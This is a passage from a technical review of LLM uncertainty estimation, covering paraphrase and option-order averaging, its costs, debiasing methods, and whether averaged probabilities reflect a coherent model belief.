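*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, October 2026) averages the score over paraphrases of each question. It also replaces the model's answer probabilities with those of a small classifier, trained on labelled questions to predict the answer from the model's internal activity. Xin and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions with six options. In the hardest setting, they calibrated on the original questions and reworded only the test questions, as might happen if users phrase questions in their own way. The table gives averages over five datasets for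 Qwen3-8B. The last column counts how many options enter or leave the prediction set when the question is reworded.

| Probabilities used | Accuracy | Coverage | Options per set | Options changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own, one wording | 65.7% | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Model's own, mean of six wordings | 65.5% | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Classifier, one wording | 80.4% | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
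| Classifier, mean of six wordings | 80.3% | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

The classifier accounts for nearly all of the improvement in set size. When Xin and colleagues trained it on the original questions alone, the sets averaged 1.37 options. Averaging over six wordings then made the sets slightly smaller and about 16% more stable.

Averaging the model's own probabilities shrank the sets but also made them less stable and lowered coverage to 86.1%, below the 90% target. When the calibration questions had been reworded too, a method that also averaged the model's own probabilities kept coverage close to 90%, so the mismatch between calibration and test questions seems to be the cause. At test time, the method averages over rewordings of a question that has already been reworded once. The coverage guarantee therefore requires that rewording twice produce the same range of questions as rewording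 once, but real paraphrasing may drift further from the original each time.

Xin and colleagues also tried a cautious alternative that uses each option's lowest probability under any wording. In the same setting, with a related conformal method, it raised average coverage over seven datasets from 90.1% to 93.0% but made the sets somewhat larger. This acts directly on disagreement because one prompt that gives an option a low probability is enough to lower its score. It also makes the result sensitive to a single bad paraphrase.

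### Errors that every wording shares

If a model confidently gives the same wrong answer under every wording, none of these measures flags it, not even the entropy of the mean. Such errors are common. In seven of Weng and colleagues' 14 cases, the 15 prompts agreed on essentially every input in the least variable tenth, yet between 15% and 30% of those labels were wrong. Kumar and colleagues kept only the causal links that at least four of the five prompts supported. For large models, this raised the share of links that appear in the published graphs from 25% to 33%, so about two thirds of the links they kept were still absent. In Mehta's experiments, 12–13% of answers were wrong even when three runs agreed.

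Wu and colleagues found groups of questions that models tended to get wrong consistently, including a cluster in the MMLU statistics test, where some concepts seem to trigger the same misconception in many models. More paraphrases would not expose these errors. Combining prompts can even hide them. Ok and colleagues found that combining option orders made the answer consistently wrong on more questions.

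Recalibration and conformal prediction can show how often shared errors occur, because they use labelled data to compare confidence with the correct answers instead of with other prompts. But they only work on average across questions. A conformal set with 90% coverage misses the right answer on up to one question in ten, and those misses are likely to include the questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly.

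A second model can sometimes identify the individual errors. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) run a second model once over the first model's answer and measure how improbable the text is under the second model, or how uncertain the second model's predictions are. These signals identified errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did on MMLU, TriviaQA and the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. But models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. In Kumar and colleagues' study, agreement across models ranked answers better than agreement across prompts for small models, but worse for large ones.

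## What averaging costs and how the cost can be cut

Averaging over K prompts takes K model calls, so it costs about K times as much as one prompt. Asking a million questions with 15 prompts each can cost under $500 with a cheap model and one-word answers, or over $1 million with a frontier model and long reasoning answers. Three to five prompts give most of the benefit, and prompts that begin with the same text can share computation. Training a model to ignore the order of answer options brings the cost back to that of one call, but probably makes disagreement between orders a less reliable sign of error.

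### Counting calls and pricing them

Averaging over five templates takes five calls per question. Averaging over the cyclic orders of n answer options takes n calls, while using all orders takes n!, which is 24 for four options, 120 for five and 40,320 for eight. Combining templates and orders multiplies the calls, so five templates with four orders each take 20.

The calls can run at the same time, so the user need not wait K times as long, but the provider charges for each one. OpenAI bills input and output tokens at separate rates. Without discounts, the cost of one question in dollars is

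$$\text{cost} = K \times \frac{T_{\text{in}}\, r_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}\, r_{\text{out}}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

where $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ are the tokens per call and $r_{\text{in}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per million tokens. Morph's *OpenAI API Pricing (2026)* gives the rates for late October 2026 as $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, a budget model, and $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. The table applies them to a million questions of 300 tokens each, answered either with a one-token label or with 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

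| Model and answer | 1 prompt | 4 prompts | 15 prompts | 24 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, label only | $31 | $122 | $458 | $732 |
| Luna, reasoning | $1,030 | $4,120 | $15,450 | $24,720 |
| Astra, label only | $3,050 | $12,200 | $45,750 | $73,200 |
| Astra, reasoning | $103,000 | $412,000 | $1,545,000 | $2,472,000 |

According to OpenAI's *Pricing*, sending requests in batches halves these prices.

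When the model reasons before answering, output makes up 97% of the cost, because the model works through the problem again for each prompt. A user with a fixed budget may then have to choose between more prompts and longer reasoning. Answers that contain only a label are cheap, but if the provider hides token probabilities, the user either gets just one vote per call or pays for a few more tokens to have the model state a percentage.

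Weng and colleagues write that safety pipelines often block content by comparing a single prompt's score with a threshold. Using Luna to screen a million short texts a day for such a pipeline would cost about $11,000 a year with one prompt, $56,000 with five and $167,000 with 15.

### How many prompts are enough

Weng and colleagues tested how quickly the benefit of averaging levels off by trying every possible subset of their 15 safety prompts at several subset sizes. The table shows the median result for each size, averaged over the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. The last column gives the share of subsets with a lower log loss than a fixed prompt that the researchers had drawn at random.

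| Prompts | Log loss | Share of the 15-prompt gain | ECE | Subsets that beat the fixed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.536 | 0% | 0.252 | 40.5% |
| 3 | 1.024 | 60% | 0.177 | 91.2% |
| 5 | 0.890 | 76% | 0.158 | 96.8% |
| 7 | 0.831 | 83% | 0.148 | 98.2% |
| 10 | 0.684 | 100% | 0.135 | 99.6% |
| 15 | 0.684 | 100% | 0.136 | 100% |

Log loss levels off more slowly than the variance formula predicts for the Brier score, probably because log loss depends more on the worst errors. The formula predicts that three, five and seven prompts will achieve 71%, 86% and 92% of the 15-prompt gain on the Brier score.

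The sudden improvement between seven and ten prompts suggests that in some cases much of the benefit comes from a single unusual prompt. Any given prompt is in 47% of the seven-prompt subsets but 67% of the ten-prompt ones, so its effect would show up in the median only for the larger subsets. The best tenth of three-prompt subsets also had a log loss of about 0.66 or less, slightly better than all 15 prompts together, but a user can't tell which three to pick without labels.

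Another way to reduce calls is to run extra prompts only on doubtful questions. Khan and colleagues grouped questions by the gap in probability between the two most likely options. At full precision, their two small models changed their answers in about 70% of pairs of orders when the gap was smallest, and in at most 2% when it was largest. However, they measured the gap after averaging over orders, and a gap from a single call would probably be less reliable. This approach also doesn't correct confident errors.

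### Fewer bits or more passes

People who run a model on their own computer can also pay for extra passes by compressing it. Much of the work in a pass can be reading the model's weights from memory, so storing each weight in fewer bits makes the pass cheaper. Khan and colleagues measure cost as the amount of weight data read, relative to one pass at the usual 16 bits. For K orders at b bits,

$$\text{cost} = \frac{K\,(b + 0.25)}{16}$$

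The extra quarter of a bit is for a 16-bit scaling factor that each group of 64 weights shares. The table shows the accuracy of the two Qwen3 models.

| Bits and orders | Cost | Accuracy, 0.6B | Accuracy, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, one order | 1.00 | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| 6 bits, one order | 0.39 | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| 6 bits, two orders | 0.78 | 53.6% | 70.6% |
| 6 bits, four orders | 1.56 | 55.9% | 72.0% |
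| 4 bits, four orders | 1.06 | 47.8% | 66.8% |
| 3 bits, four orders | 0.81 | 26.0% | 28.0% |

Two passes at 6 bits beat one at 16 bits and cost less, but part of the gain did not come from averaging. The 6-bit models were slightly more accurate even with one order, which Khan and colleagues could not explain. The second order added about 2.4 points. Four passes at 4 bits were no better than one at 16 bits, and at 3 bits the models were close to guessing regardless of the number of orders. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend using 6-bit weights and spending any remaining budget on extra orders, up to four.

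That advice is about accuracy, and the results for calibration are different. Four orders at 4 bits cost almost the same as one order at 16 bits and had less than half the ECE, with no clear change in accuracy. A user with labelled examples could probably get much of that improvement from temperature scaling at no extra cost per question.

These figures are also somewhat idealised, because Khan and colleagues only simulated the compression and left one large matrix at 16 bits. If each pass reads that matrix in full, two 6-bit passes read 1.10 times as much weight data as one 16-bit pass for the smaller model and the same amount for the larger, so they save nothing. However, processing all the orders of a question together requires reading the weights only once, so the extra orders add almost nothing to the amount read.

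### Computing the shared text once

When only the order of the options changes, most of the prompt may stay the same. A language model processes a prompt from left to right and stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value (KV) cache. The results for the question don't depend on the options after it, so the model can compute them once and reuse them for every order. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, call their version of this reuse Batch Question-Context KV caching (BaQCKV).

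Suppose the question and any accompanying passage have q tokens and the options have o. Running K orders separately means processing K(q + o) tokens, while sharing the first part reduces this to q + Ko. The saving, as a share of the original work, is

$$\frac{(K-1)\,q}{K\,(q+o)}$$

With a 200-token question, 100 tokens of options and 24 orders, the total falls from 7,200 tokens to 2,600, or by 64%. If a long passage brings the question to 2,000 tokens, the total falls by 91%.

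In tests with three models of about three billion parameters on four benchmarks, the method saved 36–55% of the tokens and 84–95% of the running time. The paper's text also mentions token savings of over 90%, but its results don't support that figure. Running time probably fell more than the token count because the method also processes the orders together.

This shortcut loses nothing that averaging would provide, since the user still gets a separate probability from every order and can see where they differ. But it only works for prompts that start with the same text, so it helps little with paraphrases of a short question.

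If a long document comes before the question in the prompt, it can be cached once and reused for every paraphrase. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $12.50 per million tokens to cache text and $1 to reuse it, compared with $10 for ordinary input. The input for 15 paraphrases of a 300-token question about a 10,000-token document costs $1.55 without caching and $0.31 with it. Asking the question once, without caching, costs $0.10.

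### Correcting the letter preference once

PriDe needs little more than one run per question, but it does not remove order effects specific to a question. In *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024) tested a similar correction that rescales the letters' probabilities so that each letter has the same average. On reading-comprehension questions, it raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B only from 61.2% to 61.9%, while averaging over all 24 orders of the answer options raised it to 68.3%.

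The probabilities still depended heavily on order. Liusie and colleagues measured the average distance between the distributions from two orders, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The correction lowered it only from 0.67 to 0.58. In tests by Guda and colleagues, PriDe nearly tripled the variance of the probabilities across orders, on average. A user who runs only one order would not see this variation.

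### Training a student to predict the average

Liusie and colleagues also trained a small "student" model to approximate a large "teacher" model's probabilities averaged over all orders. The student needs the question in only one order. Creating its training data takes n! calls to the teacher per example, one for each order, but no labels.

This worked on a fairly simple task, choosing the more coherent of two summaries. The teacher, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, was 61.6% accurate with one order of the summaries and 68.9% with both orders. A student with 330 million parameters reached 65.1% without calling the teacher.

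On the reading-comprehension questions, the same kind of student reached only 47.9%, and three others did little better than guessing. Liusie and colleagues then gave the students one answer from the teacher to correct. The best student reached 68.1%, almost matching the full average, but changing the order still affected its probabilities.

Training used about 30,000 examples, or 720,000 teacher calls. Each later question takes one teacher call instead of 24, so the calls saved equal the calls used in training after about 31,000 questions. If the alternative is averaging over just the four cyclic orders, this takes 240,000 questions.

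A student that reproduced the average perfectly would usually be less confident when the orders disagreed, but its estimates wouldn't show whether the orders disagreed or all gave the same uncertain answer. Its estimates may also be poor for questions unlike those in its training data, which Liusie and colleagues did not test.

### Training the model to ignore order

Another approach changes the original model. Guda and colleagues added a small set of weights and trained them so that each option's probability varies less when the options are reordered. The training needs no labels and cut the variance by 58% on average. However, a model could eliminate the variance by giving every option the same probability, so the training also rewards confident predictions, whether or not they are correct. This could worsen a model's overconfidence.

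In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning with labelled answers. They build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Their version pools answers from five orders of the same question's options, the four rotations and the reversed list, and also rewards answers that match the most common choice in the pool. Training on all 24 orders instead of five improved results slightly but took nearly five times as much compute.

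The main results for Llama 3.1 8B compare a trained model that reasons step by step to an untrained one that answers directly, which exaggerates the effect of training. The table uses direct answers for both. The voting columns show results for the most common answer over all 24 orders.

| Benchmark | Untrained, one order | Untrained, vote | Trained, one order | Trained, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
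| ARC-Challenge | 73.0% | 78.9% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| TinyMMLU | 54.2% | 57.0% | 66.5% | 72.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.3% | 27.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The trained model was more accurate with one order than the untrained model was when voting over 24. Much of this gain may come from training on correct answers in general. For the largest model tested, Qwen3-32B, ordinary GRPO came within one percentage point of the order-aware version on multiple-choice consistency. Voting still helped the trained model, adding 5.5 points on TinyMMLU.

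When the most common choice is wrong, the reward for consistency removes the model's incentive to give the right answer instead. Apart from small adjustments for length and format, an answer earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, plus another +1 if it matches the most common choice and −1 if it doesn't. Repeating a wrong common choice therefore earns −1 + 1 = 0, the same as giving the right answer (1 − 1 = 0).

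This kind of training could therefore turn some errors that vary with the order into errors that are the same in every order. The main results cover accuracy and consistency, so they don't show how often this happens or how it affects calibration. Anyone who uses agreement between orders to decide which answers to trust should check on labelled examples that agreement still separates right answers from wrong ones after training.

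## Whether the average describes a belief the model holds

In the most capable models tested, a single degree of belief inferred from some prompts predicts the responses to other prompts well, so it is reasonable to treat a prompt average as an imperfect measurement of that belief. In weaker models, the average depends more on which prompts the user chose. Users can't tell which case they are in by checking calibration, because an average can be well calibrated even when the model holds no such belief.

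### Two sets of prompts, two averages

Suppose a user wants a model's probability that a wild mushroom is edible, and writes six prompts in two styles. The numbers are invented.

| Prompts | Probabilities of "yes" | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it edible?" and two close variants | 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.80 |
| "Is it safe to eat?" and two close variants | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.50 |
| All six | | 0.65 |

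Using only the "edible" prompts would give a mean of 0.80, and using only the "safe" prompts would give 0.50. More prompts of the same style would not help, since a hundred variants of "Is it edible?" would only estimate the 0.80 more precisely. The 0.65 depends on having equal numbers of each style. With twice as many "edible" prompts as "safe" ones, the mean would be 0.70, and nothing about the model determines which mix is right. The objection to prompt averaging is therefore that the mean reflects the set of prompts as much as the model.

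Averages over two sets of prompts can both be calibrated and still disagree, so calibration doesn't show that an average is the model's degree of belief. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, a confidence of 0.70 on everything was as well calibrated as 0.90 on the easy questions and 0.50 on the hard ones. If two sets of prompts produced these confidences, their averages would differ by 0.20 on every question, and at most one of them could be the model's degree of belief.

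### Each response as a noisy reading

The usual reply is that human judgments vary in the same way. A person who gives 70% today and 60% tomorrow may have held one opinion throughout and put it into numbers imperfectly. Ariely and colleagues modelled human estimates as an underlying confidence plus random error. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models, treating separate conversations with a model as separate estimators of the same quantity. On this view, the difference between 0.80 and 0.50 is a measurement problem.

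The objection and the reply make different predictions once there are several questions. Suppose the user asks about four species.

| Species | "Edible" prompts | "Safe" prompts, if one belief lies behind both | "Safe" prompts, if none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

In the third column, the word "safe" lowers the log-odds by 1 for every species, so anyone who learns this shift from a few species can predict the "safe" responses for the others from their "edible" responses. The last column contains the same four numbers in a different order, and there the "edible" responses don't help predict the "safe" ones. The overall mean is the same in both cases, so averaging alone would not distinguish them. They differ in whether a value inferred from some prompts predicts the responses to others.

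### What would count as a belief

Philosophers disagree about whether passing such a test is enough to show that a model holds a belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs. For an interpretationist, the test is close to a definition of having the belief.

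Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, want more than that. They doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Economists can measure a person's confidence by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. On the other hand, researchers can inspect a model's internal activity in far more detail than a person's. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, and count it as more belief-like the better it meets four standards:

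- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions whose answers the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys the rules of logic and probability, and it doesn't change when a sentence is reworded with the same meaning.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output, so altering it changes the output in the expected way.

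A single standard is easy to satisfy by accident. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, which had identified true statements with more than 80% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 40–60% when the test included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probe was evidently detecting something that merely coincided with truth in the original data.

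A prompt average can meet the accuracy standard, but it meets the coherence standard only superficially. Adding another wording to an average over 50 hardly changes it, but this is due to the arithmetic and would be true even if every wording produced a different response. The average also fails the standard of use, because the user computes it outside the model. At best, it is evidence of a belief the model holds.

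Another approach is to define "belief" as just the probability that a model states, as *BASIL* (2025) does, without assuming anything about internal states. This convention is clear, but it counts 0.80 and 0.50 as two different beliefs about one mushroom, so the original objection still applies.

### One value behind 16 prompts

Smolin and Wilder carried out the prediction test in September 2026. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains:

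- **Medicine:** does this patient have chronic kidney disease?
- **A game of hidden roles:** in this transcript of the party game Werewolf, is a certain player secretly a werewolf?
- **Social science:** which of two versions of a survey experiment will have the higher average outcome?

The models answered 16 prompts about each case. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a five-point verbal scale, or as one of five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One was a plain question, and the other 12 presented four decisions in three equivalent ways. For example, one prompt said to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10%. Another offered a bet that would gain nine points if the patient had the disease and lose one point otherwise. A third said that missing a case was nine times as bad as a needless screening. Anyone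 who maximises expected value should switch from no to yes at 10% in all three.

The researchers then assumed that one number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. For a yes-or-no decision j, the chance of a yes depends on z through

$$\mathrm{logit}\, P(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \,\mathrm{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where logit means log-odds. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) equals $-\alpha_j/\beta_j$, and a larger $\beta_j$ makes the switch sharper. With $\alpha_j = 2.2$ and $\beta_j = 2$, the switch comes at a belief of 0.25. A belief of 0.10 then leads to a yes about 10% of the time, and a belief of 0.50 about 90% of the time.

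For the prompt that asks for a number, the stated probability varies around z:

$$a_{\text{prob}} \mid z \sim \mathrm{Beta}\bigl(z\phi,\; (1 - z)\phi\bigr)$$

This distribution has mean z, and the stated probabilities cluster more tightly around z when φ is larger. The two responses on five-point scales follow a similar formula.

These restrictions make the test meaningful, because a single real number could otherwise encode any pattern of 16 responses. Requiring $\beta_j > 0$ means a stronger belief can never make a yes less likely. Smolin and Wilder also assumed that the responses are independent given z, so z has to account for all the dependence between them.

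The test had three steps.

1. Fit the α's, β's, φ and the distribution of z on one part of the cases.
2. For each new case, infer z from a subset O of the responses, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(z \mid a_O) \propto P(z) \prod_{k \in O} P(a_k \mid z)$$

3. Use the inferred z to predict the responses outside the subset, and compare them with what the model produced.

Smolin and Wilder predicted the 13 decisions from the three likelihood responses, and the likelihood responses from the decisions. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. Concordance extends AUROC to responses with more than two values. For highly capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained 60–90% of the variance in the responses. Less capable models scored much lower.

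One number per case seems to be enough, since giving each case two hidden numbers or allowing more flexible curves left the predictions almost unchanged. For the best models, the fitted relationship also held for new kinds of prompt and new domains. A version fitted on two domains predicted decisions in the third with an AUROC close to 1. Nothing like this would be possible in the last column of the mushroom table.

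### What one stated probability already captures

If a model has a single degree of belief, one good question may reveal most of it. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based only on the stated probability with predictions based on all the other responses, and measured how much of the improvement over chance the stated probability retained. For example, if the other responses give a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability gives 0.87, where chance is 0.50, the stated probability retains 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. The actual figure was over 90% for the best models and considerably lower for weak ones.

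For a capable model, we may learn little more about its belief from many prompts than from one stated probability. Averaging may still improve calibration, since this point concerns only how well the stated probability predicts the model's other responses.

Weaker models showed framing effects, often needing a higher inferred belief to accept a bet than to take the same action under an equivalent threshold. For example, a model with a belief of 0.25 might screen a patient when told to do so above 20%, but decline a bet that breaks even at 20%. Both answers can come from the same belief, but averaging the yes and the no would not recover the 0.25. Recovering it requires working out where the model switches from no to yes under each prompt, as Smolin and Wilder did. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose switching points they plotted.

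### What the test leaves open

The 16 prompts contain different requests, so the study doesn't directly test prompt ensembles that vary only in wording.

Passing the test is also stronger evidence for a common ordering of cases than for any particular number. The formula for stated probabilities fixes the scale of z by making their average equal to z. If a different wording raised all the stated probabilities in a regular way, z would rise with them, the α's could absorb the change, and the predictions of decisions would be just as good. In the third column of the mushroom table, a model would pass the test, but nobody could tell whether its belief about the first mushroom was 0.80 or 0.50.

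A third worry is that z might only summarise the case. A 75-year-old with diabetes is more likely to have kidney disease than a healthy 30-year-old, and any sensible set of responses will reflect this. Smolin and Wilder partly address this worry with an experiment on reasoning paths. For 30 cases in each domain, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then sampled five probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

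A related experiment tested how well some responses could be predicted from others that followed either the same reasoning or different reasoning about the same case. Predictions were generally better when the reasoning was the same, sometimes by a wide margin. The case was identical in both conditions, so the inferred value must contain more than the facts of the case.

The result also complicates the idea of a model's belief, because if reasoning moves the probability, part of the belief belongs to a particular run and not to the model in general. Suppose a model concludes 0.90 in half of its runs and 0.30 in the other half. The mean of 0.60 describes the model's average conclusion, but the model did not hold that belief in any run. A prompt ensemble of reasoning models averages over such runs as well as over wordings.

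### Answers that change under checked paraphrases

In July 2026, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues reported a less favourable result in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They tested 13 models, the newest from the GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 generations, on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original, then used two automatic checks to remove those that changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed with the results on 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs. The models ran without random sampling, so differences in their answers should come from the wording.

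The table shows the results for GPT-4.1. The majority column scores the most common result over all the wordings of a question.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority | Original result differs from majority | Wordings give conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
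| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

The wordings produced conflicting results on almost a third of SimpleQA questions, but accuracy barely changed because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Across all the models, up to 47% of questions had conflicting results, and the result from the original wording differed from the majority on up to 23%. Larger models and models that reasoned at length were more consistent, but they still produced some conflicting results.

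Some of the conflict may still come from faulty paraphrases. If 4% of the accepted paraphrases changed the question, and each question had five of them, about 18% of questions would have at least one bad paraphrase. The GSM8K results are weak evidence for this. Average accuracy over the wordings was 3 to 6 points below accuracy on the original for every model, whether it started at 63% or 95%. If the drop came from a weakness in the models, it should have been smaller for the strong ones, whereas faulty paraphrases would mislead them all. The accuracy of the majority answer, which a single bad paraphrase rarely changes, fell by less for 12 of the 13 models and rose slightly for the other, GPT-3.5.

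On the factual questions, answers also count as "conflicting" when the model switches between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer. This switching is better evidence of how willing the model is to guess than of what it believes.

### Whether the two studies conflict

A model could hold a single belief and still change its answer when a question is reworded. Suppose each wording shifts the log-odds of the right answer by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the underlying log-odds are 0.3, a probability of 0.57, the model gets the question wrong under about 27% of wordings. If they are 3, a probability of 0.95, it almost never does. A single belief with moderate noise would therefore produce many changed answers on questions the model is unsure about and few on the rest. Faghih and colleagues recorded results rather than probabilities, so we can't tell from their figures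 whether the model has one noisy belief or none.

Smolin and Wilder's result is compatible with many changes in a model's responses between versions of the same case. A concordance of 0.9 means that one pair of cases in ten is in the wrong order. A model can also raise its concordance by separating very different cases, which is easier than giving the same response to every version of a borderline case.

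The studies also tested mostly different models. The main overlap is Qwen3 32B, and their results for it are broadly consistent. Smolin and Wilder found it less faithful to the instructed thresholds than GPT-5.6 Terra, and Faghih and colleagues found conflicting results on 12–35% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

A small test of newer models suggests more stability. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten moral dilemmas in two wordings each. With or without reasoning, every model gave the same yes-or-no verdict to both wordings of at least nine dilemmas. Ten pairs are too few for precise estimates, and a yes-or-no verdict can vary less than an open answer.

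The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from differences in models, tasks and measures. A direct comparison would need to apply Smolin and Wilder's test to probabilities from current models on carefully checked paraphrases.

### Whether the probabilities fit together

Beliefs should also fit with one another, and researchers can test this without knowing the right answers. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models from 2026 on the law of total probability. It gives the chance of an event X as a weighted average over the possible states h of some hidden fact:

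$$P(X) = \sum_{h} P(h)\, P(X \mid h)$$

One item asks whether a textile plant will close, given reports from several sources with different track records. One source, a newspaper, is careful with probability 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or about 0.307. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the direct answer for the overall probability with the one computed from the other three.

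He also repeated some items in three wordings to separate two sources of error, a gap that varies with the wording and a gap that remains under every wording. All the figures in the table are in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for a probability near 50%.

| Model | Average gap | Variation between wordings | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
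| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The persistent gap is a root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight, so it can exceed the average gap. The variation between wordings probably includes randomness between runs, because Potash ran each wording only once.

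This separation shows what averaging can and can't repair. If the persistent gap is μ and the variation between wordings is σ, the typical gap after averaging it over K wordings is

$$\sqrt{\mu^2 + \sigma^2 / K}$$

With ten wordings, it would fall from about 0.54 to 0.20 for GLM, but only from 0.57 to 0.32 for Gemini. The estimates for both models are uncertain enough that the true difference could be much smaller. Still, Potash found clear evidence of a persistent gap in GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, though the gap was small for GPT-6.1 Sol.

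Averaging can even create incoherence. In this invented example, each wording obeys the law exactly, but their averages don't.

| | P(h) | P(X) if h is true | P(X) if h is false | P(X) computed from the parts | P(X) asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Wording B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Average of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

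The average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. A user combining probabilities in a longer calculation should therefore do the calculation separately for each wording and then average the results.

In Potash's study, larger gaps between the direct answer and the answer computed from its parts went with larger errors in all seven models, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. However, the computed answer was closer to the truth in only 39–49% of instances. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* reports that for estimates about populations, combining estimates for subgroups did better than asking about the whole population. So a gap can indicate a problem, but it doesn't show which of the two answers to trust.

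### Coherence in one conversation and across many

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested coherence with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. A model might give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. Someone who buys a bet that pays $1 on each outcome at those prices spends $1.10 and always gets back $1.

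When the researchers asked for probabilities of future events, each in a separate conversation, they found frequent violations. Within one conversation, the stronger models were mostly coherent. A prompt ensemble uses separate conversations, where violations were more common. But coherence within one conversation may be less impressive than it looks, because the model can see its earlier answers and make the later ones fit.

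Models also differ in how coherently they revise probabilities. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models followed Bayes' rule more closely when given new evidence. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways of having a model use evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian results, while others appeared to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world were wrong, so calculating correctly from them didn't give the best answers.

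Incoherence doesn't prove that a model has no beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can hold beliefs that are not fully consistent as probabilities, as people do all the time. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise treat coherence as a matter of degree. By that standard, the average gaps of about two percentage points or less in GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are small departures from coherence.

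### Calibration without belief, and stability without truth

A model that does no better than chance can still be well calibrated if its probabilities are also close to chance. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, asked seven small, older models to sort scientific statements into four classes by the kind of causal claim they made. Pythia 1.4B was right 24.8% of the time, about the same as random guessing, but it spread its probability almost evenly over the classes, so its ECE was only 0.067. The most accurate model, Qwen 7B, was right 32.8% of the time but was usually more than 95% confident, so its ECE was much worse, at 0.49.

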